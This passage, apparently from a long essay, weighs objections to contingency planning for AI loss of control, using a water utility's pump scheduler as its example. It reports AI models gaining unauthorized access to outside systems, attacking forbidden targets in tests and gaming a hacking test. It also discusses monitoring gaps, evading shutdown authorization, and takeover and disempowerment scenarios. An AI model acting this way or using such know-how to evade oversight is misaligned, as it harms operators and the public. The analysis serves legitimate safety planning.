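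The utility should therefore bring the AI back with a smaller scope and make sure that the water system can withstand another failure. The pump scheduler could first repeat its trial on copied data, then control one pump at night, when the tank drains slowly, and then two. It would resume control during the evening peak last, if at all. Each step would have a condition for going back, such as the scheduler issuing a command that the staff cannot explain.

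The utility may also decide not to restore the AI. If a better fixed program, written during the outage, saves $150,000 a year and the AI scheduler saves $200,000, the AI adds only $50,000 a year, which may not cover the cost of monitoring and drills.

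## The objection that contingency planning is pessimistic

Backup controllers, spare crews and regular drills cost money every year, and most utilities will probably never need them against an AI that has escaped control. People who call such planning pessimistic may be making any of four independent objections: that the danger is too unlikely to plan for, that limiting AI means losing its benefits, that preparing for failure weakens the effort to prevent it, or that planning spreads alarm and gives governments too much power.

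### Is the danger too unlikely?

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, fears people who use AI to oppress and kill others more than he fears AI wiping out humanity. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives a reason to doubt a sudden AI takeover. Today's agents are much more capable than reliable. He thinks this gap protects people for now but does not expect it to last.

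The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most careful version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They expect an AI that badly misreads its instructions to fail early, because organizations normally give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. They also argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Estimates vary widely. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, CBS News reported.

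An outside review of one developer's risk estimate supports part of this claim. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review, for the research group METR, was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

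If a risk estimate is low because models are weak, it has to be redone for each stronger model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Its rating for this risk had already risen from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. A utility that scrapped its manual controls because of this year's estimate might need years to replace them.

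These estimates also concern catastrophes, but smaller failures already happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so such events were very rare. But its first search missed one of the four cases, which happened in January and was not discovered until August.

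### When a plan pays for itself

Let p be the yearly chance of a failure, L the loss it would cause, and f the share of that loss the plan would prevent. A plan that costs K a year pays for itself when

p > K / (f × L)

Suppose the water utility with three pumps spends $50,000 a year on drills, staff time and upkeep of its backup controller. A failure would cost $10 million, and the plan would prevent half of that loss. The plan breaks even if the chance of failure is $50,000 / $5,000,000, or 1% a year. If the chance of losing control of the pump scheduler is 0.1% a year, the plan prevents an expected loss of $5,000 a year, so that risk alone doesn't justify the spending.

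The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. All the figures are illustrative.

| Input | Range | Expected loss prevented each year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing control | 0.01% to 1% | $500 to $50,000 |
| Loss from a failure | $3 million to $30 million | $1,500 to $15,000 |
| Share of the loss prevented | 25% to 75% | $2,500 to $7,500 |

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, so most of the uncertainty comes from the input people know least about, the probability. The sceptics are right that if loss of control is the only reason for the plan, the decision depends on a probability that nobody can defend.

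However, the plan also covers cyberattacks, faulty updates and other ordinary failures. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 2% a year, and it would do the same damage as losing control. The plan then prevents expected losses of $100,500 a year if the annual chance of losing control is 0.01%, and $150,000 if it is 1%. It pays for itself either way. The result now depends mostly on how often ordinary failures happen, and utilities and insurers have some records of that.

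A sceptic could fairly reply that this only justifies ordinary emergency planning. The parts of the plan needed only for a loss of control, such as tests for an AI that behaves well only while staff are watching, have to be justified separately. If they cost $4,000 a year, they are worthwhile when the chance of losing control is above 0.08%. A small utility could reasonably leave them to its vendor or share them with other utilities.

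Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit calculations that rely on guessed probabilities of AI catastrophe. They prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, even if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. Keeping a crew that can run pumps by hand is one such policy.

### What the limits cost

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that careless regulation could block useful AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of the technology but raises a version of this worry, arguing that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

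Some of the benefits at stake are well measured. *Smart Urban Signal Networks* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) reports that Surtrac, a system that continually replans traffic signals, cut travel times by more than 25% and waiting by about 40% at nine intersections in Pittsburgh. DeepMind and Google said in 2019 that forecasting wind output 36 hours ahead had raised the value of Google's wind power by roughly 20%, though this was compared with wind farms that promised no deliveries in advance, which is a weak baseline. Waymo's record on city streets suggests that AI may also save lives, and a limit that keeps a safer system out of use can kill people.

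But these systems would be almost as useful under most of the limits in a contingency plan. A wind forecasting system can work without being connected to a turbine. Surtrac has to change signals quickly, so it would be useless if an engineer had to approve each change, but a simple device that prevents conflicting green lights would not make it less useful.

When DeepMind let an AI control the cooling in Google's data centres, its engineers checked each action against safety limits, let staff take over at any time and deliberately kept the AI to a narrower range than it could have used. They acknowledged that the narrower range gave up some savings in exchange for safety, but the company reported in 2018 that the system still saved about 30% of cooling energy on average.

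The water utility can estimate what its limits on the AI cost. Raising the tank's lower limit from 2.5 to 2.8 metres, so that a crew has time to take over, cuts the AI's usable range from 2 metres to 1.7, or by 15%. If the savings fell in proportion, the utility would lose $30,000 of the $200,000 it saves each year. The real loss would probably be smaller because the higher limit matters only before the evening peak. Keeping the AI away from the chlorine equipment costs nothing, since the AI never needed that access.

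Limits on AI sacrifice a lot of benefit when they take away speed or information the task needs, or when they ban AI from a whole sector. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that risk may vary more among tasks within one sector than between sectors. A ban on AI in electricity would stop its use in wind forecasting as well as in automatic switching. It could also leave known weaknesses in place. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, names power grids among the systems poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks and favors using AI to help find the flaws. A utility can allow this safely by letting the AI search a copy of its software and having staff test and install the fixes.

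A system can also earn a wider role by working reliably within limits. Skorburg describes how Waymo began with safety drivers inside a fenced-off part of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was good. Being reliable there got the cars onto real roads, which gave Waymo the data to handle harder ones. A pump scheduler could earn control of pumping during the evening peak in the same way, as long as the utility widens its scope when the evidence is good. A utility that never reviews its limits does give up benefits for no reason.

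### Does preparing for failure weaken prevention?

If a city's managers know it can survive without its AI, they may stop asking whether the AI is safe. This claim has no well-known advocate in the debate over AI and infrastructure, but it is worth testing because people have made it about many other dangers. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for cases where protection against a loss makes someone less careful to avoid it.

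The economist Sam Peltzman famously argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which offset the whole benefit in lives. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) tested the idea with data on seat belt use across the United States. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died as belt use rose. The study found no significant sign of this, and belt use reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had assumed.

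Research on bicycle helmets mostly points the same way. In *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (2019), Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen gave no support to the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, and only two clearly supported it. Gamble and Walker (2016) did find more risk-taking among people wearing helmets. They told 80 adults that they were testing an eye tracker, and mounted it on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a computer game, although a helmet could not protect them in it.

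In climate policy, many people once feared that talk of adaptation would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Evans, Milfont and Lawrence found the opposite in their experiment, *Considering Local Adaptation Increases Willingness to Mitigate* (2014). Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) studied a more tempting fix, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. In an experiment with more than 650 people in Germany, they told some participants about the spraying and then let participants spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had heard about the spraying spent more, apparently because they saw it as a threat.

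These studies all concern individuals, most of whom would suffer from their own carelessness or were giving opinions with little at stake. Companies can behave differently when somebody else will cover their losses. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) used regional politics in Germany to separate a bank's chance of being rescued from its underlying risk. A large rise in the expectation of a bailout raised a bank's probability of serious distress from 6.6% to 9.4%.

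The situation in the bank study is the closest to that of AI developers. A water utility that pays for its own fallback and still bears most of the losses from a failure has good reason to keep preventing one. But if thousands of utilities absorb the damage from a bad model, its developer has less reason to fix it. Developers should therefore have to pay for the harm, which would preserve their incentive to prevent it while letting utilities keep their fallbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accordingly want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

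Preparation might also help prevent a loss of control. Gruetzemacher suggests that strong resilience could deter a hostile AI by making it less sure that an attempt to take control would succeed. This assumes that the AI would weigh its chances strategically, and nobody has tested the idea. More simply, drills reveal faults. Staff who rehearse disconnecting an AI may find that it has an account it should never have had, and can remove that account before anything goes wrong.

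### Alarm and emergency planning around nuclear plants

Stix and colleagues worry that calling minor failures "loss of control" would be "crying wolf" and would lead the public to doubt the real danger. Nuclear power has a longer record of what happens when officials worry about frightening people.

Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, US regulators gave emergency planning a low priority. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found evidence that they did so because they trusted the reactors' safeguards and did not want to raise public concern about nuclear safety. During the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, a few thousand people in all, but about 144,000 people left. The episode shows that avoiding the subject did not keep people calm, although it does not prove that a better plan would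 have done so, because confusing official statements were partly to blame for the departures.

Regulators then required plans for a zone of about ten miles around each plant and regular exercises with state and local authorities. What happened at the new Shoreham plant on Long Island supports the objection. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that people near the plant could not evacuate in time, and refused to take part in planning. The county may well have been right about the roads, but its refusal gave opponents of the plant a way to block it. The finished plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, never entered commercial service.

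Warnings can themselves cause alarm. In January 2020 officials in Ontario mistakenly sent phones across the province an alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear plant. The message was frightening, but the reaction was fairly mild. Over the next two days people ordered more than 32,000 packs of iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid from radiation, compared with one or two hundred orders in a normal month.

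For AI, the Shoreham case suggests letting an operator prove that its own fallback works, rather than making approval depend on a body that can refuse to cooperate. Most of the planning also need not alarm anyone. A utility that practises running its pumps by hand can truthfully tell customers that the exercise prepares it for any failure.

### Does planning give the state too much power?

Kapoor and Narayanan make the strongest argument about state power in their essay on extraordinary intervention. They identify three marks of an extraordinary measure:

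- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, before any harm has occurred.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal government through emergency declarations or executive orders.

A measure needs stronger justification the more of these marks it has. Critics also fear that emergency powers will keep growing, because if supporters cannot say where they would stop, each new model or technology will bring demands for more. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and sought a way to read private messages. Courts and later officials reversed much of this, but the FBI's surveillance powers, which the critics say grew in response to terrorist attacks with dynamite, lasted.

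A utility's drills and backup controllers have none of the three marks. A law requiring every operator to have a tested fallback would have the first, but legislators would pass it in the normal way and it would burden the operators that create the risk. The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models arguably had all three, since ordinary customers lost a service because of what other people might do with it. Gruetzemacher's most severe shutdowns go much further, because they would cause catastrophic damage to everyone else to prevent something worse.

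The objection is therefore a serious one against broad shutdown powers, but it barely applies to an operator's own plan. It can also support planning, because a law written in advance, such as the pending shutdown bills, could set a standard of proof, an expiry date and a right of appeal. Officials would then have less need to improvise with export controls. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience may later be forced to adopt more burdensome and less effective measures.

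### Resilience without expecting catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is the clearest evidence that contingency planning does not require pessimism. They treat AI as a powerful but normal technology whose effects will spread over decades. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up their position on catastrophic risk as "We have work to do but we're on track." Yet their main recommendation is resilience. They want institutions that can adapt to surprises, because nobody can foresee all of AI's effects, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts this approach with "the false comfort of prediction".

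Their list of measures that would help however AI develops includes early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also want control held at the lowest level that can exercise it, which in a water system is the utility.

The incidents of 2026 changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They see an urgent need for better control of AI agents. They still don't expect catastrophe, partly because the public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. That is fair evidence about known incidents, but those would not include any in which an agent hid its tracks well.

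They also agree only partly with people who fear a superintelligence. They favour competition and openly released models so that defenders everywhere have good tools, and they accept that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The two sides could still give a water company the same advice about its pumps, even though they would give a government opposite advice about who may have the most powerful models.

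## The objection that contingency planning is not enough

People who fear a superintelligent AI could approve every drill and backup controller in a water company's plan and still think the plan misses the main danger. They expect limits on AI to erode, and they point out that an AI can attack a plant that doesn't use AI. Some fear a loss of control that nobody could reverse, while others fear a dependence on AI that grows so slowly that there is never an obvious time to act.

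### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting what AI may access, but they doubt that the limits will last. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems keep getting more capable, including in ways that could help them undermine human control.
2. The limits loosen. Companies and governments grant wider access because it pays or because their rivals have done so, or a capable AI gets around the limits by itself.
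3. Society reaches a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have enough capability and access that one malfunction could cause a loss of control.
4. Sooner or later, a system malfunctions.
5. The malfunction turns into a loss of control.

In this objection, the state of vulnerability is like a bomb that needs only a spark. The spark could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", which covers every other failure to work as intended. One example of a malfunction, which had nothing to do with the models' goals, comes from the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked about a certain very rare string of characters, the answer explained the word "distribute" instead.

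People usually discover faults like this only after they occur, so nobody can prove in advance that a system has none. Solving alignment would therefore remove one trigger for loss of control but leave these faults. Stix and colleagues conclude that in a state of vulnerability "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and that each new model, task or permission is another roll.

A long period without incidents would not prove that the safeguards are working, because an AI system might still be accumulating resources undetected.

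### How well the argument holds

The claim that limits will loosen has some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that competition can push developers to spend less on testing and reducing risk in order to release models sooner. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such commitments are voluntary. Skilled attackers can still often get past current models' safeguards, so Bengio and colleagues favour several layers of protection.

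That evidence is mostly about AI developers, and many infrastructure operators face weaker competition. A water utility is usually a local monopoly, so it won't lose customers to a rival if it doesn't let AI control chlorine dosing. But a power producer that bids against faster, AI-driven competitors has more reason to drop a slow approval step.

Regulators sometimes resist commercial pressure too. The EU's aviation safety agency studied whether airliners could cruise with one pilot at the controls, which would save airlines money. It concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as flying with two. Limits on AI will probably erode in some sectors, but not necessarily in all of them.

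AI systems will almost certainly malfunction, but the objection is weakest in moving from a malfunction to a loss of control. The odd answer about "distribute" harmed nobody. A model that sent nonsense to a set of valves could cause an accident, but it would not resist the staff who disconnected it. Stix and colleagues define the state of vulnerability as one where a malfunction is enough to cause a loss of control, so for systems in that state the last step follows almost by definition. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how many real systems fit the definition. A plant whose trips and backup controller work independently of its AI does not fit it, at least with respect to that AI.

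The word "eventually" also needs care. If each change to an AI system carries a chance p of causing a loss of control, the chance of at least one loss after n changes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in 1,000, the chance reaches 50% after about 700 changes and keeps rising toward 100%. But this assumes that p stays the same. If operators learned from each failure and halved p after every 100 changes, the first 100 would add at most 10 percentage points, the next 100 at most 5, then 2.5, and so on, so the total would never exceed 20%.

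Barnett and Reig Torra found in 2024 that a commercial airline passenger's risk of dying on a flight had roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. AI may be harder to make safer, because a new model might be better than an old one at defeating its own safeguards, which is not true of a new airliner.

Stix and colleagues give no probabilities. They reach their conclusion partly through the precautionary principle, arguing that people should assume the world is unsafe because nobody can prove it safe. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but not evidence that a disaster will happen.

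They still see a use for planning. They would prefer society to stay out of the state of vulnerability, but if it enters that state, they want loss of control to be prevented indefinitely, or kept in "perennial suspension", through testing, monitoring, restrictions on what AI can affect, and emergency response plans that are easy to carry out. A utility would therefore need to maintain its plan and keep running drills for as long as it uses AI.

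### AI that reaches a plant from outside

A utility that bans AI from its control room may still have some there. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without approval or records, for instance when an engineer pastes a fault report into a public chatbot and follows its advice. AI can also arrive through suppliers, whose products may depend on models, data, cloud services and update channels unknown to the utility. One compromised component could affect many operators who believe they are independent of each other.

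An AI system can also break into a network. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weakness for the models to find, but according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models still compromised it in every run they completed, without human help.

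*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
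| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

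The lack of defenders matters a great deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation by a security company, found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws but about the same at evading detection (success rates of 52% and 51%). It also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This may not contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and the head start may have helped.

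An office that nobody monitors between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday gives an attacker 62 hours, about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's median time. A team that watches day and night has a reasonable chance of interrupting an attack if it can recognise one.

Zero Energy simulated a company's business network. The equipment in a plant usually sits behind further barriers, but AI can get past those too. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

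Such an attack could begin without any criminal behind it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes hacking tests, run in a fully simulated world, that checked whether the model stayed within their limits. It attacked forbidden targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

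Criminals are using AI too. In September the NCSC had not yet seen attacks rise as fast as AI's abilities. By late November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

One good reply is that ordinary security still helps, since the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks was new. Another is that AI also helps defenders find flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month. Infrastructure gains less from this than offices do, because a plant often has to wait for a planned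 shutdown before installing a fix.

A utility's better reply is that only part of its plan depends on controlling its own AI. Its relief valves, unnetworked pressure switches and manual crews also protect against an outside attacker.

A widespread attack would still strain those fallbacks. Suppose an AI disables the control systems of 200 utilities that share a vendor. If the vendor has 20 repair teams and each needs three days per utility, the last utilities get their systems back after 30 days. A plan that assumes help within a weekend would fail, even if the utility had passed every drill it ran alone.

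### Losses that nobody can reverse

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. They believe this would be the most important loss of control, and no one would be left to recover from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how modern AI is made. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, developers grow the model rather than craft it, so they cannot tell what it will end up wanting. Training rewards certain results, but the wants it produces may match those results only loosely. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with almost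 no energy.

A superintelligence with strange goals would kill people even if it didn't hate them, because it would use the planet's energy and materials for its own ends. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would certainly win any conflict, even though nobody can say how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a top chess program without being able to predict its moves.

They also argue that there would be no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here a method tested on weaker systems would have to work the first time on one that could kill everyone. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can reach to repair.

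If the objection is right, manual pumps and spare fuel would not help. It assumes that current methods would give a superintelligence goals incompatible with human survival, and that greater intelligence would overcome any defence. Nobody has been able to test either claim. The agents that cheated on OpenAI's hacking test modestly support the first, since they pursued a high score in ways nobody wanted. But they were mostly indifferent to human control, and METR judged the catastrophic risk from mid-2026 models to be low. The argument concerns systems that do not exist yet, so evidence from present ones can neither confirm nor refute it.

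### Making an impossible recovery possible

Gruetzemacher agrees that a response plan is worthless once recovery is impossible, but he thinks people can reduce the number of situations where that happens. Drawing on security research at RAND, he proposes building systems that depend on physical and mathematical limits a superintelligence cannot get around, so that nobody has to outsmart it.

One of his examples is a robot that stops unless it regularly receives a coded authorization from equipment that people control. The robot's hardware would enforce this, so no change to its software could remove the check. If the code depends on a 128-bit secret key, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and greater intelligence would not make blind guessing much faster.

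He also proposes that people keep a physical way, which no cyberattack could bypass, to shut down all large power systems quickly. Monitoring the equipment that makes engineered organisms would close off another route to catastrophe, since many scenarios involve an AI that creates a disease. These measures are meant to leave an AI only with methods that risk failure or discovery, such as persuading people to help it.

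A clever attacker would avoid guessing the key, perhaps by finding a mathematical shortcut, a flaw in the chip or a guard it could bribe. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the route that works may be one nobody has thought of, just as the Aztecs could not have foreseen guns when Spanish ships arrived.

The arithmetic favours the attacker if it can try many routes. Suppose there are 20 ways to take control and each defence has a 95% chance of holding. If the defences are independent, the chance that all 20 hold is

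0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Raising each to 99% brings the total to about 82%. These figures cover only the routes on the list, and such a list can miss some. In Zero Energy, specialists designed and reviewed the network, but the models still found ways in that nobody had planted.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that much work remains. He wants experts to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, but does not know which organization could do it. He assumes that systems considered secure today would withstand a superintelligence. He also says many of the measures may achieve little unless countries adopt them worldwide. If a robot maker in one country left out the authorization chip, for example, it could undo much of the benefit.

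Both positions rest on untested assumptions about a hostile AI. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that its advantage would be overwhelming whatever people do, while Gruetzemacher assumes that people can find and close enough routes in time. His view is more plausible if the AI is only somewhat more capable than people or still depends on a few data centers, but theirs becomes more plausible the further its abilities exceed ours. Nobody knows how quickly an AI would move from the first situation to the second, so his measures are worth having but are a poor reason to build a superintelligence.

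Irreversible losses reduce the value of a utility's plan but do not eliminate it. If no response could help in half of all AI control failures, the plan would prevent half as much loss on average, and it would break even at a 2% annual chance of failure instead of 1%. The plan would still cover cyberattacks and faulty updates.

### Gradual disempowerment

An emergency plan needs a trigger, such as a pressure reading or a call from a developer. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a loss of human control that might never produce one. Their scenario involves no sudden leap in capability, and no AI has to seek power.

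People who raise this objection argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can do this work more cheaply, these institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated companies and relies on machines for its security could ignore a general strike.

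The changes would also reinforce each other. Companies that run on AI could spend their profits lobbying for weaker limits on it, and AI-made media could persuade voters to accept them. Anyone who refused to use AI would fall behind. Handing over a little more control would seem reasonable at each point, until people no longer had enough influence to reverse the process.

States that depend on oil revenue offer a rough test, because they too can do without much of their citizens' labour and taxes. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil exporters tend to be less democratic, but Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to cause authoritarian rule. The evidence therefore makes the mechanism plausible but far from inevitable. Oil states still need people to run almost everything except the wells, so they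 are a milder case than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Circuit breakers do not suit the process Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", but an operator can create its own trigger by setting a fixed limit on a number that changes slowly.

The water utility's crew needs 77 minutes to restart the pumps by hand if the shift supervisor decides alone. With the tank at its lower limit of 2.8 metres, and allowing for gauge error, the crew has 90 minutes. Suppose skills fade a little and each annual drill takes 5% longer than the last:

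| Annual drill | Time to restart the pumps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77 minutes |
| 2 | 81 minutes |
| 3 | 85 minutes |
| 4 | 89 minutes |
| 5 | 94 minutes |

A manager who compares each drill with the previous one sees that it took about four minutes longer and may do nothing. A rule that takes the AI out of service whenever a drill exceeds 90 minutes would force a decision in the fifth year. The utility could set a warning at 85 minutes to leave time for training.

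This works for one utility and one skill. It would not ensure that a national economy still needs its workers, and voters could have little influence even in a country whose utilities have excellent manual crews. Kulveit and colleagues propose larger-scale remedies, including measuring how much influence people still have, restricting or taxing AI's role, and strengthening democratic institutions. The critics are right that contingency planning is not enough at this scale, because it can preserve people's ability to run a service without AI but cannot give them a reason or the political power to do so.

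### Alignment, a pause or a ban

Many critics would put the effort into alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the right goals. Reliable alignment would protect even plants whose operators had not prepared, and it might be the only protection if somebody builds a superintelligence. Stix and colleagues list several promising lines of research but say it is unclear whether any of them will be enough. Alignment would not prevent malfunctions that have nothing to do with an AI's goals. Kulveit and colleagues add that it might not prevent gradual disempowerment either, because each AI could faithfully serve its owner while the system as a whole stopped serving people.

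Others want to stop or slow AI development. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but the leading companies carried on. In October 2025 the institute organized a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Senator Sanders's bill would make such a ban permanent in the United States.

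Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would place advanced AI chips under supervision. They suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024 and would outlaw research into more efficient AI methods. They accept that countries might have to enforce the treaty by destroying a data center.

| Approach | What it could deal with | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable alignment | AI with goals nobody intended, including a superintelligence | Pure malfunctions, criminals using AI, gradual disempowerment |
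| A pause on more capable models | Growth in AI's abilities, for as long as the pause lasts | Existing models, downloaded copies, dependence on AI already in use |
| A ban on superintelligence | The disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares predict | Failures and attacks involving weaker AI |
| Contingency planning | Failures and attacks that people can still end | Irreversible losses, society's wider dependence on AI |

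A worldwide pause in AI development tomorrow would leave GPT-6.2 Astra as capable as it is today, so a water company would still need crews and backup controllers. But no number of crews would help against a superintelligence that is able and determined to win.

### Competing for attention or buying time

Planning competes very little with alignment research for money or people. The $50,000 a year that the water utility spends on drills would otherwise go to pipes or lower bills, and its pump crews would not otherwise do alignment research. Legislators' time is scarcer, and members of Congress who pass a kill-switch law may feel that they have dealt with AI and lose interest in a ban. Hearings about emergency shutdowns could also make a ban seem more urgent.

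Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is easier to achieve politically than a pause and less technically uncertain than alignment. This is true of food reserves and manual switches, which one country can pay for by itself, but much less true of his more ambitious measures. Putting an authorization chip in every robot would require inspections and agreements among rival countries, so it would face the same obstacles as a treaty on AI chips.

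Planning can give prevention more time in a limited sense, because a utility that survives an AI failure can report what happened, and researchers can study a fault that did not become a disaster. But AI has recently advanced faster than infrastructure can adapt. In AISI's tests, AI first succeeded against a weakly defended network in April and succeeded repeatedly against a hardened one in November. Many industrial operators would need years just to change their main automation vendor. If AI keeps improving at that pace, many operators will still be preparing for one generation of models when the next arrives. Slowing AI development would give them time to catch up.

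Contingency planning could in turn make a pause safer. Unlike a ban on future systems, an order to suspend a model already in use might deprive hospitals and power companies of a tool they rely on. Officials could give that order more safely if these organisations had already practised working without the model.
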